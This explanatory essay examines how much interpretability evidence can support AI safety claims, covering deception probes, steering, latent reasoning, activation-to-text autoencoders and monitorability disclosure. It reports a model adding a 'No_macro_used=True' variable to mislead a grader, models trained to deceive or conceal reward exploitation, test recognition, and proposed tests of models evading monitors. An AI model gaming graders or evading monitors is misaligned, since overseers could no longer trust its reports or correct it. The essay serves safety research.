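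Suppose we start with a 10% suspicion that a model is deceiving its users in a set of conversations, and the probe raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A negative result lowers the suspicion to 2.3% if the probe catches 80% of real cases, but only to 8.6% if it catches 20%.

Researchers can measure the catch rate only where they know the truth, which usually means training a model to misbehave. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on easy questions in "Alice" prompts, where the models answered correctly. On hard questions in "Bob" prompts, the probes could still identify the correct answer, with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

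A probe caught 80% of the deception planted in one model, which is encouraging, but a keyword triggered those wrong answers. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might represent the truth differently, so the catch rate depends on what the model learned. A defensible safety claim would be, "On these prompts, a probe that caught 80% of the deception we planted in this model flagged nothing."

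### "This steering direction will work on the next model"

A steering vector is a list of numbers in one model's coordinates. If the next model has a wider residual stream, the old vector is too short to add to it. If the width is the same but training starts from new random weights, the two models may use different coordinates for the same feature. If the two coordinate systems differ by a random rotation, the old vector will be nearly perpendicular to the new model's direction for that feature.

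The procedure for finding a steering vector is more likely to carry over to future models than the vector itself. Paulo and colleagues tested the procedure on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs without ordinary attention. For each model, they averaged the difference between activations on examples with and without a behavior, then added a multiple of that difference to the residual stream. This worked without changes on both architectures, which have a residual stream as transformers do.

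The effects were moderate, however. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. It barely affected sycophancy in either. Paulo and colleagues also found that vectors of equal length have different effects in different models, so a steering strength chosen for one model doesn't transfer to another. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise tunes its steering settings once for each model and reuses them across six benchmarks.

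The logit lens mostly returned the input tokens in Mamba's early layers, because Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A *tuned lens*, which first applies a learned linear map and shift at each layer, gave better predictions in both designs, and those predictions improved steadily with depth.

Looped models may be harder to interpret. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined one, Huginn-3.5B, and found that how interpretable its hidden states looked depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, even within the same loop.

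A finding about a model can fail on new data even if the model hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues give the older example of GloVe word vectors. Adding and subtracting these vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. In 2023, Friedman and others simplified the internal representations of small transformers trained on nested brackets and on code. The simplified models closely matched the originals on data like the training data, but less closely on data with new structure. An explanation checked only on familiar inputs can therefore fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

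The safety claim then becomes "This procedure has found a working direction in each model we tested, and we will compute and test a new direction on the next model."

### "The model cannot plan at length without writing it down"

The transformer architecture partly supports the claim that a model cannot work out a long enough plan without writing it down, because a transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps between written tokens. But the known limits are far too loose to show how long a plan has to be before the model must write it down. The safety claim therefore has to rest on measurements of what the model does when it must answer without written reasoning.

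Models can already make short plans this way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but changing an activation at the line break could switch the ending to "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, but it shows that the model had partly settled on the rhyme before writing the second line.

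The measurement also goes out of date. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A limit measured on an earlier model would have been too low for this one.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a two-part argument. The developer shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought adds. Both claims depend on what the model has learned, but both are testable. Tests of the first claim should include fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, in case it is underperforming.

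The second part needs a readable chain of thought, which latent-reasoning models don't produce. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for readable steps in the hidden states of two kinds of latent-reasoning model, COCONUT and CODI. Each passed six hidden states back to its input before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with all the hidden steps removed, so their answers rarely depended on any reasoning in those steps.

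On arithmetic problems, the hidden steps did matter. One problem asked for the total time spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated the hidden states into their closest tokens, they found 30, then 40, then 70. Across models, they recovered a complete correct solution for up to 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly. They recovered one less often when the answer was wrong.

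These models had at most about a billion parameters, and their training replaced or imitated written solutions, which may be why the hidden steps were readable. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found only limited evidence of readable hidden reasoning in Huginn. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should use controls and causal tests before interpreting a pattern in hidden states as a reasoning step.

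The evidence could support a claim like this: "Without written reasoning, this model failed planning tasks of more than ten steps, even after fine-tuning to bring out the ability. In tests, our monitor caught 95% of the harmful plans that the model wrote out."

### "The attention map shows which text caused the answer"

A large attention weight may transfer almost no information, and the position that receives it may already mix information from several words. Wen and colleagues argue that this problem is worse in larger models. The extra layers can pass their input along unchanged, so a large model can use any solution that makes a small model's attention map misleading, along with many others.

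To find out what text caused an answer, a researcher has to change the text and run the model again. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". If a head had attended strongly to "vodka" in the original prompt, an attention map would have seemed to show that the word caused the Russian answer.

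The likely cause was in the training data, so an attention map of the prompt could not have shown it. Anthropic found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Training on these examples would teach a model to guess the user's native language from slight cues.

A better claim is "Replacing this passage with a neutral one changed the answer in 70 of 100 runs." This replacement test also works on models without attention, such as Mamba. It can miss a cause when two passages contain the same information, because replacing only one of them may not change the answer.

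### Proofs about one set of weights

All four rewritten claims depend on tests of sampled inputs, which can miss rare failures. A proof can cover every input in a defined set, but only for a fixed set of weights. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input in the set. For a model that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. For ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$, which is too many to run.

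In 2024, Gross and others showed that explaining a model's mechanism can shorten a proof about its behavior. They studied one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest number in a short list. Suppose we can show that the attention head always gives the largest number enough attention, and that copying this number raises the correct logit by more than all the other numbers together can offset. The proof then needs to check only those bounds instead of every list.

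"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" applied 102 proof strategies to 151 models trained from different random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. Explanations that matched the model more closely gave better guarantees. Researchers could reuse a strategy on another model, but they had to recompute the guarantee from that model's weights.

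The main obstacle to scaling proofs to larger models is that small unexplained errors compound. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. If each of 60 layers could at worst double an error of 0.001, the final bound would be about $10^{15}$, which is too large to be useful even if the actual error stays tiny. Designers can make proofs easier by simplifying the architecture. For example, researchers removed the normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model so that a solver could check its circuits.

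A proof also needs an exact definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "does not deceive the user". For now, developers of large models rely on other evidence.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation $h$ in place of a token embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate copy, measured by

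$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the tool does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote, because skipping this step could produce garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in the words' ordinary meaning.

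But the descriptions often contain false details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Statements about the general theme were more often correct than specific ones, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighboring tokens. Readers can check statements about the prompt against its text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning that way.

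An NLA doesn't assume that features are directions, so it might find information that a linear probe or SAE would miss. But its verbalizer is a whole language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, so its output is best treated as a hypothesis to test with other methods.

The NLA has produced some useful hypotheses. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable that read "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's description called this variable a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing like that. In a similar case with Opus 4.6, researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions as a steering vector. The model then more often did what the user asked instead of what was rewarded. This is some evidence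 that the description captured something the model used.

### What internal evidence showed before release

Developers often want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this recognition in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding. It reports them in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

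These percentages aren't estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at 50 tokens per response and counted the response if even one description mentioned a test. If each token had a 0.1% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be counted by chance. The tool also missed real cases in a blackmail test, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about being tested.

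Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Steering the model toward awareness of being tested raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. In 11 sets of tests, making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Tests and real conversations contain different text, so they would probably produce different activations even if the model had no concept of a test. Evidence about behavior is therefore more important, and the system card reports only modest effects on behavior so far.

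Another experiment measured how often interpretability tools help an auditor find a hidden motive. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its responses and to conceal this. An AI auditor that had an NLA but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

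That is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA's descriptions covered the scoring flaws when it was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but when it was trained on one two-thirds of the way through, they covered individual habits and not what those habits had in common.

Compute also limits the tool. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require about five million tokens of output, so auditors can read only selected parts of long transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an NLA seems to work on other versions fine-tuned from the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. Those versions start from the same weights, so this is only weak evidence that an NLA would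 work on a model trained from scratch.

Internal evidence is only one part of a developer's safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its main argument about misalignment into eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another claim, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, relies partly on experience with earlier models, and so on a learned regularity. Anthropic lists corresponding limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and models may be aware of tests more often than it has measured.

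### How far to rely on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His case rests on a weakness of behavioral tests, since a model may act differently when nobody is testing it.

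Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the following month that interpretability would not detect deception reliably on its own. Existing tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't prove that none exists. He saw no other method that would be reliable enough either, and recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defense.

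Both teams have since moved toward more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress directly. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes internal monitoring more urgent.

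The evidence from 2026 supports both Nanda's view of reliability and Amodei's view that internal evidence can reveal things that behavior doesn't, as it did with the macro. A tool that misses most problems can still help a developer find some of them, but finding nothing with it doesn't show that a model is safe.

Combining tools helps only to the extent that they miss different problems. Three tools that each miss 30% of problems will together miss only 2.7% if their failures are independent, but still 30% if they all miss the same problems. Linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs all assume that features are directions, so all three could miss a nonlinear feature. Adding a behavioral test or a chain-of-thought monitor should therefore help more than adding a second linear tool.

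### What developers could disclose about architecture

If a model's design is secret, outsiders can't tell which architectural guarantees apply to it. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, using opaque serial depth as the main measure. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes the company uses only internally.

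Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on a deeper model's output, since the shallow model might learn skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text.

Redwood Research also asks companies to measure how well their models can be monitored and to let outside experts check the results, perhaps every six months. In one proposed test, a model performs an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor reads the model's reasoning to try to detect the harmful task. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Companies would also publish a policy on designs that could allow much more hidden reasoning, including how they weigh performance against monitorability and roughly how much they invest in such designs.

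Redwood concedes that the reports would reveal some intellectual property. It suggests that outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This, along with reporting depth relative to an open model, would protect the design, but the public would have to trust the evaluators.

The depth bounds are also loose, which is harder to fix. Applying the same circuit simplifications to the open model, as Redwood asks, makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much reasoning a given depth allows.

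Depth is also an incomplete measure, because several copies of a model that share stored keys and values might exchange unreadable information while depth rises only a little. Redwood therefore also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate.

Developers could instead report on a model's chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes giving outsiders access to this text and publishing four indicators: whether the text is natural, whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text helps them. It finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind currently discloses all four.

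In a forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant argues that monitoring tests alone would overestimate safety and that companies should commit to limits on both architecture and measured monitorability. The two kinds of evidence complement each other because tests can detect a chain of thought that training has made unreadable, and an architectural limit on depth still applies if the model behaves differently during the tests.

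Neither proposal covers most of the architectural facts that interpretability tools depend on. To judge a claim based on attribution, probes or attention maps, outsiders would also need to know which normalization the model uses, whether its attention has gates, and whether it has one residual stream or several. Companies could disclose these facts in a few lines, though some might be valuable to competitors.
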